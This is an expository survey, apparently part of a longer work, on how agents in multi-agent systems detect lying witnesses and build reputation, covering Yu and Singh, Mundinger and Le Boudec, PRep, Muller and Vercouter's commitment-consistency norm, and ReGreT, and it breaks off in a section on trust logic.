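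Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents, with ten of each kind of liar and α = 0.1 for those that exaggerated. The average error in predicting a provider's rating fell from 0.31 to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and to below 0.05 after 8,000. The weight of complementary liars fell from 1 to about 0.2 in the first 5,000 rounds, while honest witnesses kept nearly all of theirs. Learning which witnesses to believe reduced the error much more than asking more of them. At 5,000 rounds, going from one witness to six reduced it only from 0.20 to 0.17. Yu and Singh suggest that this gain was small partly because only a tenth of the agents gave inverted ratings.

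The method is less effective against exaggeration. Negative exaggerators lost far less weight than complementary liars, even with α at 0.3. This is reasonable insofar as small lies do little harm, but they can matter near a threshold. At α = 0.1, a true quality of 0.5 becomes 0.44, which moves the dealing from "trustworthy" to "don't know".

The published update factor is also never greater than 1, so a witness cannot regain lost weight. An honest witness who happened to deal with a good provider on its bad days can therefore lose weight permanently, because the comparison cannot distinguish a lie from a different experience. The agent learns that a witness was wrong only after relying on the provider, which may be too late if the transaction was large.

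### Ignoring reports that differ too much

An agent can also judge a report when it arrives, without any record of the witness. Buchegger and Le Boudec proposed this for mobile ad hoc networks, in which devices such as phones pass on each other's data and may save battery by refusing. Under their deviation test, a device accepts a report about another device only if the report is close enough to its own current estimate of that device. Their full protocol also kept a trust value for each witness, but simulations suggested that the test worked nearly as well without these values.

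In *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, Mundinger and Le Boudec (2007) explain why a simple test is effective, in which a device accepts a report only if it differs from the device's own estimate by at most d. In their model, an honest device gets a share p of its information from direct observation and a share q = 1 − p from a liar, who always reports the worst possible behaviour, a value of zero. The device counts good and bad observations, gives older ones gradually less weight, and uses the proportion of good ones as its estimate. It therefore accepts the lie only when its estimate is at most d.

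Suppose the other device really behaves well 80% of the time, d is 0.4, and reports count as much as direct observations. If the honest device accepted every lie, its estimate would settle at 0.8 × p. With 20% lies, that is 0.64, which is above 0.4, so the device would start to reject the lies and its estimate would climb back to 0.8. With 80% lies, it is 0.16, and the device continues to accept them. The critical share is 50%, where 0.8 × p equals d exactly. In general, with true behaviour θ and a weight ω for reports, it is

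q_c = (θ − d) / (θ − d + ωd)

Below this share, liars have no lasting effect. In simulations with 20% lies, a device that started with the worst possible estimate still reached the true value. With 80% lies, the estimate moved back and forth between 0.16 and 0.8, because the device forgets old observations and can temporarily escape the false value.

A smaller d gives more protection but also makes the device ignore honest reports that would have corrected its mistakes. Mundinger and Le Boudec recommend the largest d that keeps the false value from sustaining itself, though choosing it requires some idea of how common lies are. No setting protects a device whose true behaviour is already at or below d, because the test then accepts the lies, which make a poor reputation worse.

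The result also depends on the lies being crude. If the true value is 0.8 and d is 0.4, a liar who reports 0.5 passes the test every time. Mundinger and Le Boudec left such lies for later work, but a clever adversary would use them.

The earlier paper *The Impact of Liars on Reputation in Social Networks* (Mundinger and Le Boudec, 2005) extends the model to many honest agents who also talk to each other. Liars again have no effect below a threshold. They have less influence when honest agents pass on only their direct experience than when honest agents pass on their overall opinion, which may already contain accepted lies. This supports Yu and Singh's rule against repeating hearsay.

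Pinyol, Paolucci and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond Accuracy. Reputation for Partner selection with Lies and Retaliation*, give a reason to allow some hearsay. They distinguish an agent's image of a seller, which is its own evaluation, from the seller's reputation, which is what other agents say about the seller. Agents may keep a bad image to themselves for fear of retaliation. They can repeat a reputation without vouching for it, which avoids this problem but also means the reputation can be inaccurate. In the simulations, agents that used both image and reputation found scarce good sellers faster than agents that used image alone.

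### Correcting a biased report

Discounting and filtering both discard information. A witness that always inverts its ratings is as informative as an honest one to anyone who knows it does so, yet Yu and Singh's method gives its ratings almost no weight. In *PRep*, Haghpanah and desJardins (2012) try to recover the information instead. They point out that 99% of ratings on eBay were positive, so in some markets there may be few unbiased reports to select.

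The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A witness reports how often another player cooperated. An optimistic witness reports some defections as cooperations, and a pessimistic one does the reverse. The PRep agent first plays against a target that the witness has also played, then compares the witness's report with its own results to calculate the probability of each of 15 possible biases, ranging from 70% pessimistic to 70% optimistic.

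An agent can then correct the witness's reports about players the agent has never met. Suppose a witness changes 40% of defections into cooperations and reports 14 cooperations in 20 rounds. If the true number of cooperations is c, then 14 = c + 0.4 × (20 − c), so c is 10.

Haghpanah and desJardins compared PRep with HAPTIC, a model that uses only direct experience. Agents using PRep averaged a payoff of 2.17 per round, compared with 1.89 for those using HAPTIC. A perfectly honest witness would have raised PRep's payoff only to 2.18. They also compared PRep with TRAVOS, which discounts unreliable reports. After ten direct dealings, the average error in estimating a target's competence was 0.043 for PRep and 0.078 for TRAVOS. PRep's advantage disappeared after about 30 direct dealings, when agents had little need for the reports.

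PRep can miss a witness's bias if the target's behavior gives the witness nothing to distort. For example, an optimistic witness has no defections to hide when it describes a player who always cooperates, so it looks honest. In a test with 100 witnesses whose biases were evenly spread, PRep classified about 28 as unbiased, but only about seven were. Several encounters with the same witness would reduce this problem.

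A more serious limitation is that PRep assumes a witness has the same bias towards everyone and that the witness doesn't know which of its reports the agent can check. A witness that tells the truth about players the agent knows and lies only about strangers would defeat it. Yu and Singh's weights have a similar weakness, since a witness can gain weight by reporting accurately on small matters and then lie about a large one.

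### What counts as a fraud?

All these defences start from a score that somebody has already given. Yu and Singh's agent compares a report with its own rating ρ, and Mundinger and Le Boudec explicitly assume that devices can tell good behaviour from bad. Muller and Vercouter noticed that this skips the "very first step", which is to detect the fraudulent behaviour.

That step may be easy in electronic commerce, where buyer and seller usually have at least an implicit contract and the buyer can check whether the goods arrived. Agents that only exchange information have no contract, so Agent 1 has no basis for scoring Agent 4's answer about the Méliès, and Agent 4 could even earn a good rating for replying quickly. Muller and Vercouter kept the idea of reputation, with separate values for different sources of evidence, but they first needed a rule for judging messages, as a contract provides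 for judging a sale.

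## 2004 and 2005: a lie defined as a contradiction between commitments

Muller and Vercouter first approached lying through a definition of fraud based on the deceiver's beliefs, which they presented at LCMAS 2004, a workshop on logic and communication in multi-agent systems. They say that it extended the definition by Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, and that they moved away from it because of Singh's objections to mental states. In 2005, they instead defined a lie using only messages that other agents can observe. An agent lies if its commitments contradict one another, or contradict what it has accepted from others, and it cannot clear up the contradiction when another agent challenges it.

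Muller and Vercouter (2006) revised some of the definitions in a later paper, *Using Social Commitments to Control the Agents' Freedom of Speech*, which appeared in the collection *Agent Communication II* (Dignum, van Eijk and Flores, 2006). Both versions use the same basic method, but some of the differences affect who counts as a liar.

### What a commitment contains

In the 2005 version, a commitment has seven fields. The format is a slightly modified version of one by Fornara and Colombetti, who had designed an agent language around commitments. When Agent 6 answers Agent 4's query about *Shrek*, its message creates this commitment:

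| Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number | 002509 |
| Debtor | The agent that makes the commitment | Agent 6 |
| Creditor | The agent to which it is answerable | Agent 4 |
| Utterance time | When the debtor sent the message | Saturday 2 October 2004, 8 am |
| Content | A logical formula that says what the debtor answers for | plays(Méliès, Shrek, Saturday 7 pm) |
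| Validity time | The interval during which the commitment applies | Saturday, 8 am to 7 pm |
| State | Where the commitment is in its life | Active |

(The published formula actually names a cinema called "A&E", presumably a leftover from an earlier draft.)

The state field can take five values. A commitment is pending until its validity time begins and then becomes active. It becomes fulfilled if the debtor does what it committed to do, and violated if the debtor does not. It becomes cancelled if the debtor withdraws it or the creditor refuses it. A commitment to a statement such as Agent 6's is presumably fulfilled if the statement turns out to be true.

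A commitment store contains all the commitments that one agent has made to another up to a given time. Muller and Vercouter took the idea from the philosophers Hamblin, Walton and Krabbe. Each ordered pair of agents has its own store, so Agent 6's commitments to Agent 4 are kept separate from Agent 4's commitments to Agent 6.

Since no agent sees every message, the 2006 version gives each agent its own incomplete copy of the stores. Two agents can therefore disagree about the state of a commitment, with one listing it as violated until a third agent shows that agent a cancellation it missed. The 2006 version also replaces the identifier with the combination of debtor, creditor, utterance time and content, so no central registry has to assign numbers.

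### The consistency norm

Two commitments are inconsistent if each is pending, active or fulfilled and their contents cannot both be true. A store is inconsistent if it contains two inconsistent commitments. Two stores taken together are inconsistent if either one is inconsistent, or if a commitment in one is inconsistent with a commitment in the other.

An agent can change its mind by cancelling a commitment, since cancelled commitments are ignored when checking for contradictions. Fulfilled commitments are still checked. If Agent 6 says that *Shrek* plays at 7 pm and the film is shown, the agent cannot tell Agent 3 at 9 pm that there was no showing without contradicting its earlier commitment.

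A pending commitment can be part of a contradiction under the 2005 definition but not under the 2006 one, in which Muller and Vercouter renamed the state "inactive" and required both commitments to be active or fulfilled at the same time. Suppose Agent 6 promises to send Agent 3 next week's programme on Friday, and tells Agent 5 that it will send the programme to nobody on Friday. If both commitments become valid only on Friday, the contradiction can be detected immediately under the 2005 definition, but not until Friday under the 2006 one.

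Both versions compare commitments two at a time, so they miss contradictions that arise only among three. Agent 4 could tell Agent 2 that *Shrek* is playing at either the Méliès or the Royal, tell Agent 3 that it is not at the Méliès, and tell Agent 1 that it is not at the Royal. Any two of these statements can be true together, but the three cannot all be true.

For an agent a, let In(a) be everything that other agents have committed to a, and Out(a) everything that a has committed to other agents. The norm of 2005 is then

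O(not (In(a) ∪ Out(a) → ⊥))

where ∪ joins the two sets and → ⊥ means "is inconsistent". In words, everything an agent has committed to others, together with everything others have committed to it, must be consistent. The norm applies to every agent in the system.

### Three prohibited situations

An inconsistency always involves two commitments, so an agent can breach the norm in only three ways. Muller and Vercouter call the breach a contradiction in sending when both commitments are in Out(a), in receiving when both are in In(a), and in transmitting when one is in each.

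Agent 4 commits a contradiction in sending if it tells Agent 3 that *Shrek* plays at the Méliès at 7 pm, but tells Agent 1 that the film plays at the Royal at 8.30 pm and not at the Méliès. The contradiction comes from the words "not at the Méliès". The showing at the Royal is consistent with what Agent 4 told Agent 3, because a film can play at two cinemas on the same evening.

Agent 4 may change its mind, as long as it cancels its commitment to Agent 3 before it tells Agent 1 that the film is not showing there. If it tells Agent 1 first, it is in breach until it cancels. The requirement is reasonable because Agent 3 may be relying on the old show time, and the cancellation warns it. However, the norm sets no deadline for cancelling. An agent that wanted Agent 3's user to miss the film could send a false show time in the morning and cancel it just before the film starts.

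A contradiction in receiving arises when Agent 3 tells Agent 1 that *Shrek* plays at the Méliès at 7 pm and Agent 4 tells it that the film does not play there. Agent 1 has sent only its original query, but both claims are now in In(1), so Agent 1 violates the norm. To comply, it must refuse at least one of the claims, and it can choose which.

This rule treats an agent as a possible liar because of what others have said to it, which seems odd. Its purpose is to keep agents from silently accepting incompatible claims and later relying on whichever one suits them. But it also lets two accomplices put any agent in breach by sending it contradictory messages. Muller and Vercouter dropped this case in 2006 and kept the other two, under the names "contradiction of the debtor" and "contradiction in transmission".

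The original cinema example, in which Agent 4 reverses Agent 6's answer about the Méliès, is a contradiction in transmitting. Agent 4's own statements are consistent, and so are the statements it has received, so an observer can see the contradiction only by comparing the two sets. To comply, Agent 4 must explicitly refuse Agent 6's claim before it answers Agent 1.

Agents therefore accept by default whatever they do not refuse, which can burden a well-informed agent. Suppose Agent 3 has the correct programme of the Méliès and receives a false message that *Shrek* is not playing there. If it ignores the message and later gives someone the correct show time, it has contradicted a claim it formally accepted. An agent that receives many false messages has to refuse each one before it can tell the truth without such a contradiction.

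Muller and Vercouter say that a contradiction in transmitting exists only if Agent 4 answered Agent 1 after receiving Agent 6's message, but the 2005 formula does not include this condition. The 2006 formula does compare times, but it uses the time Agent 6 sent its message rather than the time Agent 4 received it. If Agent 6 sends its message at 8.00, Agent 4 answers Agent 1 at 8.02, and Agent 6's message reaches Agent 4 at 8.05, then Agent 4 appears to have contradicted information it did not yet have. Agent 4 would also have no refusal to produce in its defence.

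A more serious weakness is that Agent 4 can comply with the norm and still mislead Agent 1, by sending Agent 6 a refusal and then telling Agent 1 that the film is not at the Méliès. When an agent cancels its own statement, it warns the agent that was relying on it, but a refusal goes only to the agent that made the statement, so Agent 1 never learns of it. Agent 6 learns that Agent 4 has rejected its answer, but may not know who asked the question.

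### Challenging a suspect

A breach of the norm is only grounds for suspicion, because the observer may have missed a message. In the 2005 procedure, an agent x that suspects another agent y takes three steps:

1. It sends y copies of the contradictory messages and says that it suspects y of lying.
2. If y can, it replies with a message that removes the contradiction.
3. If the contradiction still stands, x considers y a liar and updates its trust in y.

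Suppose Agent 2 has overheard Agent 4 tell Agent 3 that the film is at the Méliès and tell Agent 1 that it is not. Agent 2 sends Agent 4 copies of both messages. If Agent 4 cancelled the first commitment at noon and made the second at 12.05, it can send Agent 2 the cancellation, and Agent 2 corrects its copy of the commitment store. A cancellation made after the accusation should not count, because then any liar could escape by retracting once caught. The wording of the second step is slightly ambiguous on this point, but Muller and Vercouter say elsewhere that Agent 4 must show it cancelled one commitment before creating the other.

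Muller and Vercouter later specified that the evidence must be a digitally signed message with non-repudiation, so Agent 4 cannot deny having sent its two statements. The signature is less useful for checking Agent 4's defence, because Agent 4 signs its own cancellations. It could write one after the accusation, date it to noon and claim to have sent it to Agent 3. Agent 2 could ask Agent 3 whether the cancellation arrived, or insist on a signed receipt from Agent 3, but the published procedure includes neither check. It also sets no deadline for a reply, so an observer has to decide how long to wait before concluding that a silent agent is lying rather than disconnected.

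In the 2006 version, if Agent 4 has no defence, Agent 2 marks one of Agent 4's commitments as violated. Violated commitments no longer count towards inconsistency, so Agent 2's records become consistent again. In a contradiction in transmitting, only one of the two commitments is Agent 4's, so Agent 2 marks that one. In a contradiction in sending, both are Agent 4's, and Agent 2 may use its trust model to choose which to mark. Agent 2 can therefore be certain that Agent 4 broke the norm but wrong about whether *Shrek* is playing at the Méliès.

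Muller and Vercouter also argue that a lie detected this way counts as fraud, because it combines a violation with a deception, which is itself a loss for the victim. But the procedure establishes only the violation, since Agent 1 may have distrusted Agent 4, ignored its answer and so not been deceived.

### Tracing a claim to its source

An agent that receives two incompatible claims doesn't know which sender to challenge. Possibly neither lied, because the senders may have different information. In the 2005 version, the receiver sends the conflicting messages to a group that includes at least both senders. The receiver can add other agents, and would probably choose ones with a high reputation.

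An agent that gets such a request can argue for or against one of the claims, point to an earlier message on which a claim was based, pass the request on to others, or ignore it. Arguments are meant to lead to a consensus about the facts. Muller and Vercouter regard such disagreements as differences of opinion rather than lies, and refer to other researchers' argumentation methods without choosing one.

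Pointing to an earlier message is more useful for catching liars, because it lets the receiver follow a claim back through the agents that relayed it. Muller and Vercouter illustrate this with four abstract agents, which could be Agents 1, 4, 5 and 6 in the cinema network. Agent 6 tells Agent 1 directly that *Shrek* is not playing at the Méliès, but tells Agent 5 that it plays there at 7 pm. Agent 5 passes the show time to Agent 4, and Agent 4 passes it to Agent 1. The investigation then goes as follows:

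1. Agent 1 notices that Agents 4 and 6 have told it incompatible things, and asks Agent 4 to justify its claim.
2. Agent 4 produces the message it received from Agent 5.
3. Agent 1 asks Agent 5 to justify that message, and Agent 5 argues that the show time is right.
4. Agent 5 then produces the message it received from Agent 6.
5. Agent 1 compares this message with the one that Agent 6 sent it directly, and finds that Agent 6 has contradicted itself.

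The apparent disagreement between Agents 4 and 6 is now a contradiction in sending by Agent 6. Agent 1 can challenge Agent 6 in the usual way, since Agent 6 may have cancelled its commitment to Agent 5 before it wrote to Agent 1. Agents 4 and 5 have a defence because they passed on what they received.

Muller and Vercouter say that this defence lets an agent that relays a message defer its responsibility to its source if there is a lie. In Singh's account, by contrast, a debtor cannot transfer a commitment on its own. The two positions are compatible if Singh's concerns who holds the commitment and theirs concerns who is to blame for the lie. Agent 4 may still owe Agent 1 a correct show time, even though Agent 6 is to blame for the lie.

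To use this defence, each relay has to keep the messages it relied on and be willing to show them. If Agent 5 ignores the request in step 3, the trail ends there and Agent 1 never learns that Agent 6 contradicted itself. Muller and Vercouter say that ignoring a request makes no difference to the process, which is true of an agent with nothing relevant to show but not of Agent 5. The messages in an investigation can also be lies. Muller and Vercouter left detecting such lies to future work, although they note that agents could treat these messages like any others.

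### Four difficult cases

The procedure can fail to identify a liar that tells everyone the same falsehood. Suppose Agent 6, which holds the programme of the Méliès, tells every agent that *Shrek* is not playing there. Agent 6 never contradicts itself, and if nobody has told it otherwise, it doesn't contradict anything it has accepted. If Agent 3 sends Agent 1 the correct show time, Agent 1 will notice the conflict and start an investigation. It will trace the false claim to Agent 6, but find only that Agent 6 disagrees with Agent 3. Agent 1 may come to believe Agent 3, but the procedure gives it no grounds for calling Agent 6 a liar.

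Telling everyone the same lie protects an agent that relays information less well than it protects the original source. If Agent 4 accepts Agent 6's claim that the film is at the Méliès and then tells everyone that it is not, any agent that sees Agent 6's message and one of Agent 4's can detect the contradiction. To avoid this, Agent 4 would have to refuse Agent 6's claim first.

The method handles a lost cancellation well if the accused agent has kept a copy. An observer may have been disconnected when Agent 4 sent the cancellation, or unable to read it because it was encrypted. The challenge exists largely for such cases. But if Agent 4 has deleted its old messages, it cannot defend itself and Agent 2 will treat it as a liar. An honest agent should therefore keep its cancellations and refusals for as long as anyone might challenge it.

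An honest agent that repeats false information from another agent is also fairly safe, because repeating a claim does not contradict it and the agent can show where the claim came from. Agent 4 would have more trouble defending itself if its error came from outside the system, such as from a poster the cinema forgot to take down, because it would have no message to show. Even then, it would count as a liar only if it contradicted itself.

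The method cannot detect a true statement that misleads. Agent 4 might tell Agent 1 only that *Shrek* plays at the Royal at 8.30 pm, and leave out the Méliès because the Royal's owner pays it to. The statement is true and contradicts nothing Agent 4 has heard, but Agent 1's user may conclude that the Royal is the only choice. Muller and Vercouter set aside hidden information, arguing that peer-to-peer networks already solve this problem through redundancy. Redundancy works in their example because Agent 3 also knows about the Méliès and answers Agent 1 directly. If Agent 1 could learn about the Méliès's programme only through Agent 4, the omission would go undetected. A norm requiring relays to pass on every answer would make the omission a violation, but an observer would then have to prove that a message was missing.

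### What the method assumes

Some of these weaknesses come from the norm itself, but the method also depends on conditions that may not hold in a real network.

The first condition is that agents cannot deny sending their messages. Without it, Agent 4 could claim that Agent 2 had forged the evidence, and Agent 2 could in fact forge it. Digital signatures meet this condition if each agent keeps its signing key secret and the others know which key belongs to whom.

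Agents also need a shared formal language, so that they can translate each message into a commitment and tell when two contents conflict. The 2006 version assumes a function that returns true if two contents are inconsistent. This is easy for "plays at the Méliès" and "does not play at the Méliès", but other pairs require knowledge of the subject. The 2006 example lists both *Nemo* and *Shrek* at the Royal at 8.30 pm, so a function that treated the Royal as having a single screen would find a contradiction between two true statements. In ordinary language, the function would also have to deal with vague or ambiguous wording.

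Someone also has to see both halves of a contradiction to detect it. Suppose ten bystanders each overhear any given message with probability 0.3, independently. A particular bystander sees both halves with probability 0.3², or 9%, and at least one of the ten does with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. If the bystanders pooled everything they overheard, the probability of detection would rise to (1 − 0.7¹⁰)², or about 94%. A bystander working alone would also miss any relevant cancellation 70% of the time, so many honest corrections would look like lies until it issued a challenge.

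These numbers are only illustrative, and neither the 2005 nor the 2006 paper reports an experiment. Muller and Vercouter later tested the fuller L.I.A.R. model in a peer-to-peer framework. They suggest that designers could deploy agents to spy on communications and detect lies. This would improve coverage, but it conflicts with users' interest in privacy, and agents could escape it by encrypting their messages. Overhearing is not always necessary. In a contradiction in sending, each of the two recipients holds one half of the contradiction, and they could detect it by comparing the messages they received, if they had a reason to.

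The consistency checks must also be fast enough to be practical, particularly when some of the agents run on mobile phones from 2004. An agent that checks a new commitment against 1,000 old ones makes 1,000 comparisons, while checking all 1,000 against one another takes 499,500. This is manageable if the content of each commitment is a single show time. If the contents are long logical formulas, even one comparison can be slow, because no known algorithm decides quickly in every case whether two such formulas can both be true. Checking groups of three or more commitments would catch contradictions that don't appear in any pair, but it would take more computation.

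### Why specify correct conduct?

Muller and Vercouter rejected existing methods of fraud detection, most of which searched large databases of past transactions for suspicious patterns. They thought the programs would be too heavy and slow for agents that have to decide as messages arrive, and that each agent would find few frauds because it has only a small part of the traffic. They also considered work by Lomuscio and Sergot, who used deontic logic to describe violations in terms of the complete state of a system, including the internal state of every agent, but nobody can list those states in an open system.

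Muller and Vercouter disagreed mainly with Yu and Singh, who had modelled particular kinds of lying witness. They thought it better to specify how agents should behave and treat any departure as suspect, so that designers would not have to predict every kind of deception. This is a considerable advantage in an open system, because if someone writes an agent that lies in a new way, the existing norm covers the lie as long as it produces a contradiction.

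However, the consistency norm allows deceptions that produce no contradiction, some of which Yu and Singh's method can detect. A witness that inverts all its ratings is consistent, so no agent could find it guilty of lying under the norm, but Yu and Singh's method would steadily reduce its weight. That method requires agents to deal with providers first, though, whereas Agent 2 can detect Agent 4's contradiction before anyone leaves for the cinema.

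## 2005: from a detected lie to a decision about trust

When Agent 2 confirms that Agent 4 lied about the Méliès, it knows what to do with that message, but it will be unable to check many of the later messages Agent 4 sends. In the second half of Muller and Vercouter's 2005 model, agents turn confirmed lies into reputation values and use these values to decide whether to accept later messages. Each decision concerns only whether the agent can rely on the sender to respect the consistency norm in that particular message.

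### Five roles and four values

A reputation value is only as good as the evidence behind it, so Muller and Vercouter begin with who supplied and judged the evidence. They distinguish five roles, following earlier work by Conte and Paolucci:

| Role | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Target | Has its conduct judged by others |
| Observer | Sees the raw data, which here are messages |
| Evaluator | Turns the raw data into a judgement, such as a reputation value |
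| Gossiper | Passes on observations or evaluations of the target |
| Beneficiary | Holds the resulting reputation value |

One agent can play several roles. When Agent 2 overhears two messages, finds that they conflict and lowers its own rating of Agent 4, it acts as observer, evaluator and beneficiary, and no agent acts as gossiper.

Each agent keeps up to three values for every other agent, plus one general value:

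| Value | Source |
|---|---|
| Direct experience | Messages from the target to the beneficiary that the beneficiary has found to be lies or sincere |
| Forwarded observations | Messages that gossipers pass on and the beneficiary checks for itself |
| Others' evaluations | Ratings that gossipers pass on |
| General disposition to trust | No evidence about the target, only the agent's inclination to trust agents it knows nothing about |

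Muller and Vercouter call all four values kinds of reputation, even those that draw on no other agent's report.

The definition of direct experience fits the cinema example poorly. Agent 4 sent its false answer to Agent 1, so the lie should count as direct experience for Agent 1, while Agent 2 only overheard it. In the example, however, Agent 2 updates its direct-experience value and Agent 1 updates its value for forwarded observations. These updates make more sense if the values depend on how the evidence reached each agent, because Agent 2 saw both messages itself, but Agent 1 needed Agent 2 to supply one of them.

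Muller and Vercouter also don't explain how an agent determines that a message is sincere. If finding no contradiction were enough, Agent 1 would have raised its rating of Agent 4 for the false answer, because it had seen only half of the contradiction.

### Forwarding the evidence or the verdict

Agent 2 can warn Agent 1 about Agent 4 by forwarding Agent 6's message or by reporting that it has lowered Agent 4's reputation. Agent 1 records the two warnings differently. Agent 1 can check the forwarded message against the answer it got from Agent 4, so it lowers its observation value for Agent 4 once it confirms the lie.

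It records a mere report under others' evaluations, which have less authority because it has to take Agent 2's word for them. The report could look the same if the Méliès were paying Agent 2 to discredit Agent 4.

Forwarded messages can also mislead, since Agent 2 can leave out a refusal that Agent 4 sent before answering Agent 1. But if Agent 1 challenges Agent 4, Agent 4 can produce the missing refusal. If Agent 2 had sent only its verdict, Agent 4 would have nothing specific to answer.

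Raw messages also help avoid counting the same lie more than once. If Agents 2, 3 and 5 all overhear one lie and each sends a verdict, Agent 1 may count three lies by Agent 4. If they forward the raw messages instead, Agent 1 can recognize them as copies.

Sabater had to deal with this problem less directly in ReGreT, a trust and reputation model for electronic commerce in which witnesses send ratings. An agent using ReGreT builds a graph of the witnesses that have dealt with the target and looks for groups linked by frequent interaction. In each group, it asks only the agents whose removal would split the group or, if there are none, the agent with the most links. This reduces repeated stories, but the agent still cannot tell whether two particular ratings refer to the same event.

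Verdicts are still useful because a single number can summarise a year of dealings. Forwarding the messages instead would take more bandwidth, reveal what other agents had said to each other, and require Agent 1 to repeat all the consistency checks.

### Why "unknown" is not zero

Reputation values run from −1 (strong distrust) to +1 (strong trust). A value of 0 means the agent has information about the target but cannot form a positive or negative opinion. An agent with no information uses a separate value, "unknown".

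Muller and Vercouter introduced the value "unknown" because any starting number would rank a newcomer against agents with a record before the newcomer had done anything to justify that rank. With a high number, a malicious newcomer could do damage before anyone caught it lying. A low number would put honest newcomers at a disadvantage to equally honest agents that arrived earlier, and the system would gradually become less open.

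Recording a value as "unknown" keeps the records accurate, but an agent still has to decide what to do with a newcomer's first message. If all three specific values are unknown, the agent relies on its general disposition, so a trusting agent is exposed to malicious newcomers and a suspicious one turns honest newcomers away. A known liar that returns under a new identity is also treated as a newcomer.

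The dilemma may be milder for messages than for purchases. A buyer that refuses to deal with a new seller learns nothing about its goods, but Agent 1 can reject a newcomer's answer and still keep it to compare with later messages. An honest newcomer could so build up a record before anyone relied on its answers, if the agents count sincere messages in its favour.

When an agent has no record, ReGreT can also assign it a default reputation based on its role or company, or infer one from the agents it associates with. Sabater describes this inference as based on prejudice, since it does not depend on the agent's own behaviour. If several relays connected with the Royal had lied, a new relay with the same connection would start with a poor reputation. That might protect Agent 1, but it would penalise an honest relay for the others' lies.

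### The decision rule

When a message arrives, the beneficiary consults its values in order of reliability:

1. It accepts the message if the direct-experience value is above a trust threshold and rejects it if the value is below a distrust threshold.
2. If that value is unknown or lies between the thresholds, it applies the same test to the value for forwarded observations.
3. If it is still undecided, it tests the value for others' evaluations.
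4. If that does not settle the matter either, its general disposition to trust decides.

Each of the first three values has its own pair of thresholds, so a designer can demand stronger evidence from less reliable sources. Muller and Vercouter give no thresholds for the general disposition, but it must produce a yes or no because nothing comes after it.

They justify the order by what can go wrong with each source. Gossipers can lie about both observations and evaluations. Even an honest gossiper may have missed something, and the beneficiary does not know how reliable the gossiper's senses are. With an evaluation, the evaluator may also have interpreted the evidence differently than the beneficiary would.

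The following case uses invented numbers. Agent 4 has sent Agent 1 a few answers, with mixed results. Agent 2 has forwarded messages that show Agent 4 contradicting its sources several times, while three other agents have sent Agent 1 very positive ratings of Agent 4.

| Source | Value for Agent 4 | Distrust below | Trust above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Undecided |
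| Forwarded observations | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.6 | Distrust |
| Others' evaluations | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.7 | Not consulted |
| General disposition | 0.3 | – | – | Not consulted |

Agent 1 rejects Agent 4's new message. The high ratings do not affect the decision, which protects Agent 1 if they come from accomplices. If Agent 2 had not forwarded anything, the observation value would be unknown, and Agent 1 would have accepted the message because of those ratings.

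### Separate values or a single score

A plain average of the first three values in this example is 0.13, which slightly favours Agent 4, because the unverifiable praise would have cancelled out the documented lies. Muller and Vercouter keep the values separate because they represent different points of view and an agent does not need all of them in every situation. Separate values also let Agent 1 explain its decision by pointing to the messages that Agent 2 forwarded.

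ReGreT combines its sources into a single value, but it does so more carefully than a plain average. Each value comes with a measure of its own reliability. For direct experience, an agent compares what the other party agreed to with what it delivered, and gives recent dealings more weight. The reliability of the result depends on the number of dealings n and on how much their outcomes vary:

reliability = sin(πn / 2m) × (1 − deviation)

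Here m is the number of dealings after which more experience adds nothing, so the sine term stays at 1 once n reaches m. If m is 10, two dealings with identical outcomes give a reliability of 0.31, and five give 0.71.

In a second invented case, Agent 1 has a direct-experience value of 0.6 for Agent 4, based on two answers, and an observation value of −0.9, based on a dozen lies documented by other agents. Under Muller and Vercouter's rule, with the thresholds in the table, Agent 1 accepts the next message without considering the observation value, because 0.6 is above 0.5. Sabater combines two estimates of a witness's credibility by giving the better source a weight equal to its reliability and the other source the remaining weight. The same kind of weighting here gives 0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × (−0.9), or about −0.44, so Agent 1 would be wary.

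A liar could exploit the fixed order by treating Agent 1 well until its direct-experience value passed the threshold. Agent 1 would then ignore warnings from other agents until that value fell below the threshold again. The thresholds also create sharp jumps, because a direct-experience value of 0.51 overrides all other evidence while a value of 0.49 decides nothing. The rule gives only a yes or a no, so it does not help Agent 1 choose between two relays it trusts. A combined score would rank them.

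A single score has the opposite weakness, because enough favourable ratings can outweigh a proven lie. ReGreT reduces this risk by giving less weight to witnesses that have been wrong before, one of several defences from that period against false witnesses. The better choice probably depends on the evidence. Separate values suit a network where agents can forward signed messages, because favourable ratings should not outweigh a proven contradiction. When nearly all the evidence is ratings, there is less to lose by using a single score.

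A designer could keep the sources separate and still record how much evidence each value rests on. Demolombe makes a related distinction in *Graded Trust* (AAMAS Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies, 2009). Agent 1's trust in Agent 4's sincerity would have one grade for how regularly Agent 4 believes what it says and another for how strongly Agent 1 believes in that regularity. After two honest answers, Agent 1 might think Agent 4 is nearly always sincere but hold this belief only weakly. Muller and Vercouter's single number from −1 to +1 cannot represent both grades.

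### The missing update formula

Muller and Vercouter specify which value changes after a lie, but not by how much. They refer to other researchers' functions for combining ratings and make no assumption about which one an agent uses.

As a result, the thresholds have no fixed meaning. Suppose Agent 1's direct-experience value for Agent 4 is 0.8, its trust threshold is 0.5, and it scores a lie as −1. Under the simple learning rule that Sen and Sajja used, one lie reduces the value to 0.62 with a learning rate of 0.1, and to 0.26 with a rate of 0.3. Agent 1 would still trust Agent 4 in the first case but would have to consult other evidence in the second. Until a designer chooses a formula, nobody can calculate how many lies an agent can tell before its value falls below the threshold, or how many honest messages it needs to raise it again. Muller and Vercouter supplied a numerical rule later,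 in L.I.A.R.

Leaving the formula unspecified suits an open system, where nobody can force agents with different owners to calculate reputation in the same way. But it makes exchanged ratings harder to interpret, since a rating of −0.4 from Agent 2 may reflect one serious lie or many minor ones. Agent 1 avoids this problem if it receives the original messages and applies its own formula.

### A logic of trust and reputation

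Leturc and Bonnet, in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, divide research on trust into assessment, which often combines testimonies to estimate an agent's reliability, and reasoning about trust. Vercouter moved from assessment to reasoning when he worked with Herzig, Lorini and colleagues on *A logic of trust and reputation* (2010). In a preliminary version, *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation* (2008), they objected that numerical models lose important properties of trust and reputation.

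Their starting point was a definition by Castelfranchi and Falcone. Agent i trusts agent j to do action α in order to achieve φ if four conditions hold:

- i has the goal φ
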